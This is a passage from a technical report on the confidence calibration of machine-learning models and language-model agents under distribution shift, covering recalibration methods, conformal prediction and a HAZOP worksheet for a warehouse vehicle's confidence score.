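| Six other datasets | Reward for correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

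The reward for correctness lowers expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, probably only because it raises accuracy. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time would have exactly this ECE and a ranking value of 0.50.

After training on HotpotQA with the new reward, the model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the other datasets. The latter is about half the base model's error, but still far too large to read the model's stated percentage as a probability. Training on mathematics problems gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. The ranking value of the model trained on HotpotQA hardly changed between HotpotQA and the other datasets, much as the clinical models continued to rank patients well while their calibration worsened.

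In a test on code, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models trained with this reward still stated only a few different confidence values, and gave the same values to correct and incorrect answers, so a threshold couldn't separate them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the problem to the start of training, when a model may almost always state the same few percentages. Because it rarely tries others, it can't learn from the reward when they would be better. The paper's remedy, teaching the model to use a wider range of percentages before reinforcement learning, improved both calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks.

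### Stated confidence in recent commercial models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions required mathematics or spatial reasoning, while others asked for a particular word in a well-known book or for facts that the models could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

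Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guesses with a stated confidence of 25%. Not all five were necessarily badly calibrated, because poor separation of right and wrong answers also raises the score. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show severe miscalibration. The separation term, q(1 − q), is at most 0.25, so the calibration term must be at least 0.117, which corresponds to a typical gap of at least 34 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy.

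Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and words in books. Flash-Lite was also worse calibrated than Google's previous generation of models, so calibration does not necessarily improve in newer models.

It is unclear whether longer reasoning improves calibration. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Part of the improvement over low effort could come from better accuracy rather than better calibration. Damani and colleagues cite a study by Mei and colleagues (2025) that found that deeper reasoning could make models more overconfident.

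Another test covers some newer models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six of them 102 questions about images of charts and tables:

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
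| Grok 4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |

A stated confidence of 98% was about right for GPT-5.6 Sol but 13.5 points too high for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had nevertheless tied for the best score in *ConfidenceBench*. Users therefore can't apply one correction to all models, or assume that a model's calibration on one task will carry over to another task.

Sánchez also tested document search in a simulated finance office, with five of these models and one other. When the folder contained only relevant documents, the models answered 83% to 89% of questions correctly. When it also contained irrelevant ones, they answered 68% to 81% correctly. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. If so, a confidence threshold would not have caught the additional errors. The study comes from one author at a company. It has only 41 document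 questions, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

### Other languages

Calibration tends to be worse outside English. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* cites one study that found this for question-answering models in general, and another that found larger calibration errors in languages with little training data and in languages very different from English. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, identify post-training as a cause. On two benchmarks covering 29 and 42 languages, post-training on data from widely used languages significantly raised confidence even in languages with little data, but accuracy there improved little or not at all. A fixed confidence threshold would then let more wrong answers through, as happened with the warehouse vehicle's replacement camera.

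Translating an English test set by machine is a cheap way to test a model in another language, but the results can be too favourable. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that the same questions were easier for models when a language model, rather than a person, had translated them.

### Long tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching the web or running code. If each of 20 steps is right with probability 0.98 and one error ruins the result, the agent succeeds only 67% of the time. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) argue in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that calibration methods for single answers are not enough for agents, because errors compound in this way and the agent's tools add uncertainty.

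It is also less obvious what an agent's confidence should refer to. Several actions may be reasonable at one step, so "this step is correct" has no clear meaning. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead defines the target as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

Agents are often extremely overconfident about whether they will succeed at a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded on 22% of tasks. Predictions made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration.

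*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports similar numbers for the halfway point of long tasks, with a mean confidence of 77.05%, a success rate of 30.77% and an ECE of 46.29%. The ECE is almost equal to the gap between mean confidence and success rate, which means that the agents were overconfident in almost every bin. For one model on web-search tasks, confidence predicted failure poorly until shortly before the end, no matter how the researchers asked for it. A supervisor who waited for a low confidence score before stopping an agent would often get the warning too late.

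*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence and found that all three produced overconfident scores. It concluded that the scores can still rank cases but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities.

### Differences for a hazard analysis

The warehouse camera model has two possible outputs, and a person can label each crossing by looking at the image. The technician's language model is harder to score because it could give thousands of different answers, some of them partly right. Multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty, which is one reason *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) uses them to compare calibration across languages. But good calibration on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of good calibration on free-text answers.

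When models answer in free text, a person or program has to judge which answers are correct, and errors in judging distort the measured calibration. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and always states 93% confidence. If the judge accepts every right answer but also 30% of the wrong ones, the measured accuracy is 93%, and the results don't show the model's overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as judges sometimes accept wrong answers. Sánchez audited the automatic grader in his study and found that several conclusions depended on the grader.

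Correctness of the answer may also be the wrong criterion. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety in industrial operations should be judged by each proposed action. A model could correctly identify a cooling fault in a reactor and still recommend a step that breaks a procedure or relies on a faulty sensor. The framework records the model's confidence along with the proposed action, but an action that fails any of five mandatory checks is ineligible, whatever its other merits. In the warehouse, a calibrated 95% for "worn brake pads" would not mean that the vehicle is 95% likely to be safe after the repair the model suggests.

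An operator who uses a model through a provider's service may also have no control over when the provider changes it, and even a little additional training can change how well confidence scores work. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well several scores identified bad outputs during training. Between the end of the first pass through the training data and the end of training, performance fell by up to 0.290 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested.

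Finally, a person may act on the stated confidence. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) cautions that better calibration could increase users' trust in answers that are still wrong, though it does not measure this effect. In a hazard analysis, such trust would weaken human review as a safeguard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a technician who checks them all catches 80% of the wrong ones, so 10 get through. If 40 of the 50 have a stated confidence of at least 95% and the technician stops checking recommendations at that level, all 40 get through, along with 2 of the other 10, for a total of 42.

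## Can recalibration, ensembles or conformal prediction restore reliable confidence?

Engineers can correct a model's confidence directly if they have labels from the new site, but they usually have to choose a correction before they have those labels. The simplest method, temperature scaling, uses only labels from the old data.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits z by one positive constant, the temperature T, before the softmax. The confidence is then the largest value of softmax(z / T). After training, Guo and colleagues fix the network's weights, run it on held-out labelled data and choose the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). Since T is the only unknown, the minimisation takes a fraction of a second.

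Here is the effect on the camera model's logits of 5.2 for "clear" and −1.0 for "person":

| T | Logits after division | Confidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 and −1.0 | 0.998 | Clear |
| 1.5 | 3.5 and −0.7 | 0.984 | Clear |
| 2 | 2.6 and −0.5 | 0.957 | Clear |

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature T never changes the predicted class, because the largest logit stays largest. But with a T of 1.5 or 2, the confidence is below the acceptance threshold of 0.99, so the vehicle slows down.

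Suppose every held-out image produces the same gap of 6.2 between the two logits, and 98% of the outputs are right. The negative log-likelihood is lowest when the confidence is 0.98. This requires a gap of ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89, so the temperature T is 6.2/3.89, or 1.59. If the model produces the same logits at a new site but only 90% of its outputs are right, the correct T is 2.82. The old T still gives a confidence of 0.98, which is 8 percentage points too high.

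Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. When this assumption holds, the method works well. It reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits a separate parameter for every pair of classes, overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

With two classes, temperature scaling also keeps the scores in the same order. Accepting outputs that score at least 0.99 after dividing the logits by 1.5 is the same as accepting those that score at least 0.999 before. The vehicle's engineers could therefore get the same decisions without scaling by moving the threshold, and no temperature can separate a crossing where the model missed a person from an empty crossing with the same score.

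### Old temperatures on new data

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested temperature scaling on a natural kind of shift. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog", from some subtypes and tested them on other subtypes. On 25 categories from ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, but its mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. The table shows its ECE before and after temperature scaling with labels from familiar subtypes:

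| Dataset | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | New, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 2.5% | 1.4% | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Living-17, animals | 4.5% | 2.2% | 27.6% | 19.6% |
| Nonliving-26, man-made objects | 4.4% | 1.6% | 26.5% | 18.7% |
| iNaturalist, species | 10.3% | 1.4% | 19.3% | 8.3% |

Temperature scaling also helped on the new subtypes, but testing it only on familiar ones would have made the problem look almost solved. Fitting the temperature on the new subtypes closed most of the gap, but this requires labels for them and a way to tell which inputs are new.

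Ranking also got worse, and rescaling the confidence does not repair this. The probability that a right output scores higher than a wrong one fell by 0.05 on iNaturalist and by 0.15 to 0.18 on the other datasets.

More varied training data helped. When Su and colleagues spread the same number of training images over four subtypes per category instead of one, ECE on new subtypes rose by 23 points rather than 31. For the warehouse, this suggests photographing many kinds of work clothing rather than taking more pictures of one kind.

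In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from temperature scaling on satellite images with simulated cloud. At medium severity, it raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs.

### Calibrating on altered images

One remedy is to fit the temperature on images like those expected after the shift. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) alters held-out images by random amounts in random directions, then fits an ordinary recalibration method to them. For every network tested, this gave a lower average ECE on altered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images than fitting to clean images did.

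Salvador and colleagues, who used pixelated photographs in place of new images in the tests described earlier, also propose a version that needs no images from the new site. It fits a single temperature to all levels of pixelation together.

Both methods depend on how closely the alterations resemble the real shift. Su and colleagues compared new subtypes with 15 standard image corruptions, such as blur and noise, set to strengths that reduced accuracy by the same amount. The corruptions lowered mean confidence by 17.3 points on average, but the new subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. The network was therefore more overconfident on the new subtypes, and a temperature fitted to corrupted images would tend to correct too little for them.

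### Outlier images in the calibration set

Roschewitz and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on natural shifts. Their eight tasks include classifying animals from new subpopulations, wildlife photographed at new locations, mammograms from other scanners and tissue slides stained at other hospitals. For each task, they trained six networks from scratch and fine-tuned four or five foundation models (large networks already trained on broad data). They did this with each of five training methods, producing 420 models in total, and applied ten recalibration methods to them.

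For single models, the most effective step was to add unrelated images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, and labelled each one with equal probability for every class. They then fitted the temperature to the combined set.

Textures need no human labels, but adding them to the calibration set raises the temperature. Suppose the set has 1,000 camera images, of which the model classifies 980 correctly, and engineers add 100 textures. Each texture counts as half right, so if every image again produces a logit gap of 6.2, the best confidence is (980 + 50)/1,100, or 0.936, and T rises from 1.59 to 2.31. At the new site, where accuracy is 90%, the confidence is now less than 4 points too high instead of 8. On the old data it is more than 4 points too low, and the vehicle would slow down at every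 such crossing.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that outlier images gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even medical ones whose images look nothing like textures. On five of the eight, they also found the trade-off that the example illustrates, between calibration on shifted data and on unshifted data.

Using outlier images mattered more than the choice of recalibration method. Energy-based scaling, which uses outliers to set a different temperature for each input, previously had the best reported results on synthetic corruptions. But when Roschewitz and colleagues gave simpler methods the same outliers, the differences between methods were no longer statistically significant. With fine-tuned foundation models, plain temperature scaling with outliers had the best average calibration over shifted and unshifted data on six of the eight tasks.

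Lehmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they replaced the final classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions can become less certain far from its training data. The change roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

### Changing the training instead

Some training methods are designed to prevent overconfidence. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower value. With two classes and the 5% smoothing that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the targets are 0.975 and 0.025. Entropy regularisation favours predictions that spread probability over the classes. Focal loss gives less weight to examples where the network already assigns the correct class a high probability.

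Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for networks trained from scratch. On two of them, it halved the ECE of standard training. After recalibration, however, no training method was consistently better than the standard one. Engineers who plan to recalibrate therefore have little reason to change their training method to improve calibration.

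Other training methods penalise miscalibration more directly. Krishnan and Tickoo's loss function penalises uncertain correct outputs and confident wrong ones. Engineers can also use it in place of the negative log-likelihood to fit a temperature. Tomani and Buettner alter training images in the direction that most increases the network's loss, then penalise the difference between confidence and accuracy on those images. Across nine kinds of altered CIFAR-10 images, their method had an average ECE of 0.127, compared with 0.178 for an ensemble and 0.329 for a standard network. These nine alterations were synthetic, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would handle new clothing or new equipment.

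Pretraining had a larger effect. In Roschewitz and colleagues' study, fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method was used. A network of the same design trained from scratch did not share this advantage, so it came from pretraining rather than size. Su and colleagues found a smaller benefit on ImageNet, where pretraining reduced the increase in ECE on new subtypes from 19.2 points to 12.8.

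Pretraining on images from the intended field does not necessarily give better calibration. Lehmann and colleagues tested three kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and in all 15 cases networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a higher ECE than networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two groups of networks also differed in design and size, so the pretraining data may not be the only cause.

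### Adjusting for distance from the training data

A single temperature makes the model less confident about every image, familiar or not. Density-aware calibration instead adjusts the temperature for each input. It uses the network's internal features to measure how far the input is from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and lowers the model's confidence when that distance is large.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that the method substantially improved calibration on mammograms, made little difference on three tasks, and made some recalibration methods worse on tissue slides.

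The method can only work if unfamiliar inputs produce unfamiliar features. Su and colleagues tested whether a related distance measure could distinguish new subtypes from familiar ones. It ranked a new subtype as more novel than a familiar one only 45% to 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A network that learns only the category "dog" doesn't need features that separate breeds, so a new breed can produce features similar to those of familiar breeds. Starting from a pretrained network raised the figure to 75% on ImageNet.

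### Ensembles

An ensemble helps only where its members make different errors. Suppose an ensemble averages three camera models, which give "clear" probabilities of 0.998, 0.998 and 0.60. The average is 0.865, so the vehicle slows down. But if all three models miss a worker in grey clothing and output 0.998, the average is still 0.998.

Roschewitz and colleagues combined three networks at a time and found that the ensembles were better calibrated than their members on both shifted and unshifted data. Calibrating each member before averaging gave the lowest ECE on shifted data, but calibrating the average was better on unshifted data for five of the tasks.

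Outlier images were very useful for single models but often made ensembles worse. This may be because averaging already lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so the extra reduction from the outlier images goes too far. The best results overall came from fine-tuned foundation models, each calibrated by ordinary temperature scaling and then averaged.

Later results are less favourable to ensembles. Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles only partly reduced calibration error under medium cloud. For one network, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at medium severity but raised it by 0.027 at the highest severity. The ensemble's members were small classifiers trained on top of the same fixed network, which probably made their errors more alike than those of separately trained networks. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label every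 pixel of street scenes, also concludes that ensembling alone does not reliably correct miscalibration under image corruption.

These studies used simulated corruption or a different task, so they do not replicate Roschewitz and colleagues' comparison. Neither Su and colleagues nor Lehmann and colleagues tested outlier images in the calibration set, so their results neither confirm nor contradict that finding.

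### Importance weighting and label-shift correction

Importance weighting uses the density ratios described earlier to fit a temperature for the new site. Salvador and colleagues describe two such methods, CPCS and TransCal. Both estimate the ratios by training a second classifier to distinguish old images from unlabelled new ones. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an old image a 0.8 probability of being new, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The engineers then choose the temperature T that minimises a weighted calibration error.

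In the earlier example with failing lamps, the weighted error rate of the accepted outputs was 0.6% instead of 0.2%. If every accepted output has a logit gap of 6.2, the temperature T rises from 1 to about 1.21, and the confidence falls from 0.998 to the correct 0.994 without any new labels. The correction holds only under covariate shift, and engineers must repeat it whenever the shift changes.

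Pure label shift requires the Bayes' rule correction described earlier. When people become more common, this correction makes "clear" outputs less confident and "person" outputs more confident. Temperature scaling can't reproduce this effect, because a higher T lowers the confidence of both outputs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the confidence score with a set of labels. The set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, called the coverage, such as 90%. An unambiguous image might produce the set {clear}, while an ambiguous one might produce {clear, person}. The vehicle would keep its speed only if the set were {clear}.

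To build the sets, engineers run the model on labelled images that it was not trained on. For each image, they compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct label. Suppose nine images produce these values, in order:

0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55, 0.90

For 80% coverage, they take the eighth value, because 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8. This value is 0.55, so the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 0.45. An image with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 gets one label, and an image with 0.53 and 0.47 gets both.

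The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same distribution as the nine old ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It is therefore among the lowest eight with a probability of at least 80%. More precisely, the images must be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The model need not be calibrated or even accurate, although a poor model produces larger sets.

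This coverage is an average over all crossings, so even a system that always output {clear} would reach 99%. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each class. For 99% coverage of people, they need at least 99 labelled images of people. At 20 crossings an hour, the vehicle would take about 500 hours to collect them. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so with only 99 images, there is about a 5% chance that the actual coverage is below 97%.

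With separate limits, the vehicle would assign the set {clear} to at most 1% of the people present, compared with the 18% it now accepts as clear. The guarantee still holds under pure label shift, because it covers only images of people, and their appearance does not change. However, the vehicle would probably slow down much more often at empty crossings.

Other shifts can break the guarantee. In the multimodal tests described earlier, coverage fell below its target for two pairs of datasets.

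**Covariate shift.** *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the coverage guarantee by weighting each old image by the ratio of its density under the new distribution to its density under the old one. The new image also receives a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The guarantee is no longer free of assumptions about the distribution, because the ratio must be known and the relation between images and labels must stay the same. Errors in an estimated ratio can reduce coverage.

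The sets can also become useless. Suppose eight of the nine old images are bright, each with a weight of 0.56, and one is dim, with a weight of 5. A new dim image also has a weight of 5. The nine old images then hold only about 65% of the total weight, so no finite limit reaches 80%, and the set must contain both labels. The vehicle would slow down at every dim crossing until the engineers had collected more dim images.

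**Streams with feedback.** Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no assumption about the shift, but the system must learn the correct label after each output. It starts with a target miss rate α and adjusts the working rate α_t after every output:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the set left out the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast α_t adjusts. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next sets larger. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, one miss lowers α_t by 0.00495, and it takes 99 outputs without a miss to bring it back to where it was.

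Over a long period, the miss rate approaches α whatever happens to the data, but nothing is guaranteed for any particular output or day. Even after 10,000 crossings, or 500 hours, the average miss rate with these settings is only guaranteed to be at most about 3%. The method also adjusts only after the vehicle has missed someone, and the vehicle rarely learns the correct label. The laser scanner could provide some labels, but not when the scanner itself fails.

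### Assumptions and labels

| Method | What engineers must know or assume about the shift | Data needed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | There is none | Old labels |
| Calibration on altered images | The alterations affect accuracy and confidence as the real shift does | Old labels, sometimes unlabelled new images |
| Outlier images | The added caution roughly fits the loss of accuracy | Old labels, unrelated images |
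| Distance-based temperature | Unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features | Old labels |
| Ensemble | The members make different errors on new data | None, or old labels to calibrate the members |
| Importance weighting, weighted conformal prediction | It is covariate shift with a known density ratio | Old labels, unlabelled new images |
| Label-shift correction | Only the class frequencies change | Old labels, unlabelled new images |
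| Conformal prediction with a limit per class | Only the class frequencies change | Old labels for every class |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Nothing | A label after every output |
| Temperature refitted at the new site | The site will not change again | New labels |

Grey work clothing is hard for every method that uses only old labels. It changes how people look, may leave the network's features almost unchanged, and can cause errors in every member of an ensemble.

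Even recalibrating on new labels may not make the vehicle safe. In the earlier example, workers in grey clothing led to 6 false clears among 900 accepted crossings, so 99.3% of the accepted outputs were right. If all 900 outputs had a confidence of 0.998, a temperature fitted on new labels would lower it to 0.993. That is still above the threshold of 0.99, so the vehicle would accept the same 900 crossings and miss the same 6 of the 10 people present.

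## How can the confidence signal deviate, and how does a HAZOP record it?

Recalibration can correct confidence scores that are too high or too low, but a score can also be missing, out of date or on the wrong scale. Any of these faults could cause the vehicle to drive through an occupied crossing at full speed. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a systematic way to look for these faults while engineers can still change the design.

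### The HAZOP procedure

The chemical industry developed HAZOP to examine flows through pipework. The standard guide to the method is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), usually cited as IEC 61882. Its worked examples also cover automatic train protection and emergency planning.

A HAZOP needs a team who know how the system works and how its users operate and maintain it. The team divides the system into nodes, each with its own function, such as a pump or a data link. For each node, it lists the parameters that matter, such as temperature or flow, and the design intent for each.

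The team then combines each parameter with a list of guidewords to find possible deviations from that intention. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) gives two examples from chemical processing. "Temperature" and "more" give "temperature too high", and "flow" and "reverse" give product flowing backwards.

For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any further action. In the row for "temperature too high", the cause might be a failed cooling pump, the consequence a burst vessel, the safeguard a relief valve and the action installing a second thermometer.

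The table lists the classical guidewords, which Guiochet adapts from the 2001 edition of IEC 61882. The last column gives the meanings that Molloy and McDermid propose for perception systems.

| Guideword | Classical meaning | Meaning for a perception system |
|---|---|---|
| No | The design achieves no part of its intention | The system misses a relevant object |
| More | Quantitative increase | It reports more objects than are relevant |
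| Less | Quantitative decrease | It reports fewer objects than are relevant |
| As well as | The intention, plus something extra | It reports an object that is not there |
| Part of | Only some of the intention | It fails to report an object that is there |
| Reverse | The logical opposite | A value has the wrong sign, so a pedestrian walking away seems to approach |
| Other than | Something quite different | It assigns the wrong class |
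| Early | Too soon by the clock | It identifies an object sooner than necessary and may react needlessly |
| Late | Too late by the clock | It identifies an object too late for safe behaviour |
| Before, after | Wrong order | Not used |
| Intermittent | Not in the classical list | An object or its class comes and goes between images |

### Guidewords for learned components

Molloy and McDermid leave out "before" and "after" because they are interested in which objects the system has found, not the order. They add "intermittent" because of actual malfunctions. In the seconds before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, its software repeatedly changed its classification of her. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would move along the turning lanes when she was crossing the road. The accident is also an example of "late",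 because the software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies HAZOP to an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers into it. The paper analyses three levels: the whole system, the development of the machine-learning model, and the layers inside the model. For the development level, it redefines the guide words "more" and "less" as too much or too little data, and "part of" as an incomplete definition or setting.

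They also add five guidewords: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). Qi and colleagues call the dangers on the two lower levels latent hazards, because they can't cause harm directly. A miscalibrated score likewise does no harm until the vehicle's speed control acts on it.

Molloy and McDermid apply their guidewords to the contents of a scene, and Qi and colleagues apply theirs mainly to data, settings and development steps. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, goes further and treats a model's confidence as a parameter. Chambers works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for workplace safety. His example is much like the warehouse vehicle: a small self-driving flatbed that carries parts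 between machines in a factory and uses cameras and a laser sensor to avoid people. Two rows of his worksheet are relevant here:

| Column | Row on confidence | Row on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Path planning | Control system |
| Parameter | Model confidence | Algorithm state |
| Guideword | Overconfidence | Drift |
| Deviation | The vehicle is overconfident about its clearance from obstacles and attempts risky manoeuvres | Performance degrades over time and movements become erratic |
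| Causes | Poor validation of confidence scores, no measure of uncertainty | Changes in the surroundings, concept shift, ageing equipment |
| Consequences | Collision, damaged goods, system lockout | Unpredictable behaviour, higher energy use, lower output, minor collisions |
| Safeguards | Human supervision, limits on where the vehicle may go | Periodic software updates, performance monitoring |
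| Actions | Explain the confidence scores, include uncertainty in path planning | Detect drift as it happens, adapt the control strategy |

Chambers calls the worksheet conceptual. HSE funded the work, but according to his slides, the opinions are his own and do not necessarily reflect HSE policy, and the content does not alter existing guidance. A company therefore cannot present this method as something the regulator requires or endorses.

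The first row is useful because it requires a safety team to examine the confidence score. But "overconfidence" already names the deviation, so it doesn't prompt the team to consider underconfidence. The classical guide words "more" and "less" would cover both. The recommended explanations might help engineers find out why a score is high, but would not show how often outputs with that score are wrong.

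The row on drift lists software updates as a safeguard, but an update can also cause a deviation if engineers chose the acceptance threshold for the previous model version.

### A worksheet for the warehouse vehicle

For the warehouse vehicle, the node is the link between the camera model and the speed control, and the parameter is the confidence score. The team must first write down the design intention. For every image, the speed control should receive one score between 0 and 1, in time to brake. The score should come from the approved version of the model and describe the whole crossing as it is now. Each score should match the share of outputs with that score that are right, and outputs with higher scores should be right more often.

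Each guideword suggests a way to violate part of this intention. Rows marked "constructed" in the table were invented for the warehouse example. Only the row for "more" is based on a published row about confidence. The row for "drift" is adapted from Chambers's row on the state of the algorithm.

| Guideword and deviation | Possible cause | Effect on the vehicle | How it would show | Safeguard | Origin |
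|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No:** no score arrives | The camera software crashes | It slows down, or keeps its speed if the program treats a missing score as a pass | Gaps in the message log | Slow down unless a valid score arrives | Constructed |
| **More:** the score is too high (overconfidence) | Work clothing that the training data lacked | It keeps its speed at more occupied crossings | Labelled crossings, more emergency stops by the laser scanner | Measure the accepted error rate on site, keep the scanner independent | Chambers, adapted |
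| **Less:** the score is too low (underconfidence) | A new camera with lower contrast | It slows down at more empty crossings | A lower share of accepted crossings, then labelled crossings to confirm the reason | Recalibrate with labels from the site | Constructed |
| **Part of:** the score covers the class but not the location | The model reports a position without a score for it | It keeps its speed because the model places a person beside the crossing instead of on it | Positions that disagree with the laser scanner | Measure position errors separately and add a safety margin | Constructed |
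| **Other than:** the score comes from another model version or uses another scale | A software update | It applies the threshold to scores for which nobody chose it | Wrong version number, values above 1 | Check version and range before using the score | Constructed |
| **Reverse:** wrong outputs score higher than right ones | A worker in grey hides clutter on the floor, so the crossing looks emptier | It keeps its speed at occupied crossings and slows down at empty ones | Labelled crossings where errors become more common as the score rises | Test the ranking near and above the threshold | Constructed |
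| **Late:** the score is out of date | An overloaded computer | It keeps its speed although someone has since stepped onto the crossing | Time stamps | Reject scores above a maximum age | Constructed |
| **Intermittent:** the score jumps across the threshold from image to image | A flickering lamp | It acts on one high score, or brakes and speeds up repeatedly | Scores from successive images | Require several high scores in a row | Constructed |
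| **Drift:** the match between score and accuracy changes over months | A lens that slowly gets dirty | It gradually produces more false clears | Labelled samples taken at intervals | Repeat the measurement, clean or recalibrate the camera | Chambers, adapted |
| **Perturbed:** someone alters the image or the score | A printed pattern on clothing, an intruder on the network | It keeps its speed at a crossing that the attacker has chosen | Possibly not at all | Protect the data link, keep the scanner independent | Constructed, with a guideword from Qi and colleagues |

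Some of the safeguards resemble those for the underwater vehicle. Qi and colleagues suggest keeping the maximum safe distance when the system is uncertain and using a common clock to synchronise data and results.

### Missing, misread and changing scores

The guideword "no" can reveal a fault in a single line of code. When a calculation fails, software often produces a "not a number" value, and any check of whether that value is greater or less than a number returns false. A program with the rule "keep speed if the score is at least 0.99, otherwise slow down" therefore slows the vehicle down, but one with the rule "slow down if the score is below 0.99, otherwise keep speed" keeps its speed. The two rules are equivalent for every normal score, so ordinary tests would not reveal the difference.

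An "other than" deviation can have an equally large effect. Suppose an update makes the camera model report confidence as a percentage, so that 0.998 becomes 99.8. With two classes, the confidence in the chosen class is at least 50, so every "clear" output now exceeds the threshold of 0.99. A check for values above 1 would catch this.

Molloy and McDermid also recommend that a system detect and reject physically impossible values. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths, at least in part because it did not respond to such values. However, a range check would not detect a new model version whose scores also lie between 0 and 1 but relate differently to accuracy. To detect that change, the speed control has to check the version number.

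A late score can be perfectly calibrated for the image it was computed from. If the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and the score is 1.5 seconds old, the vehicle has moved 3 metres since the camera took the image, and a person may have stepped onto the crossing. Calibration tests would not reveal this problem, because they compare each score with the correct label for the same image.

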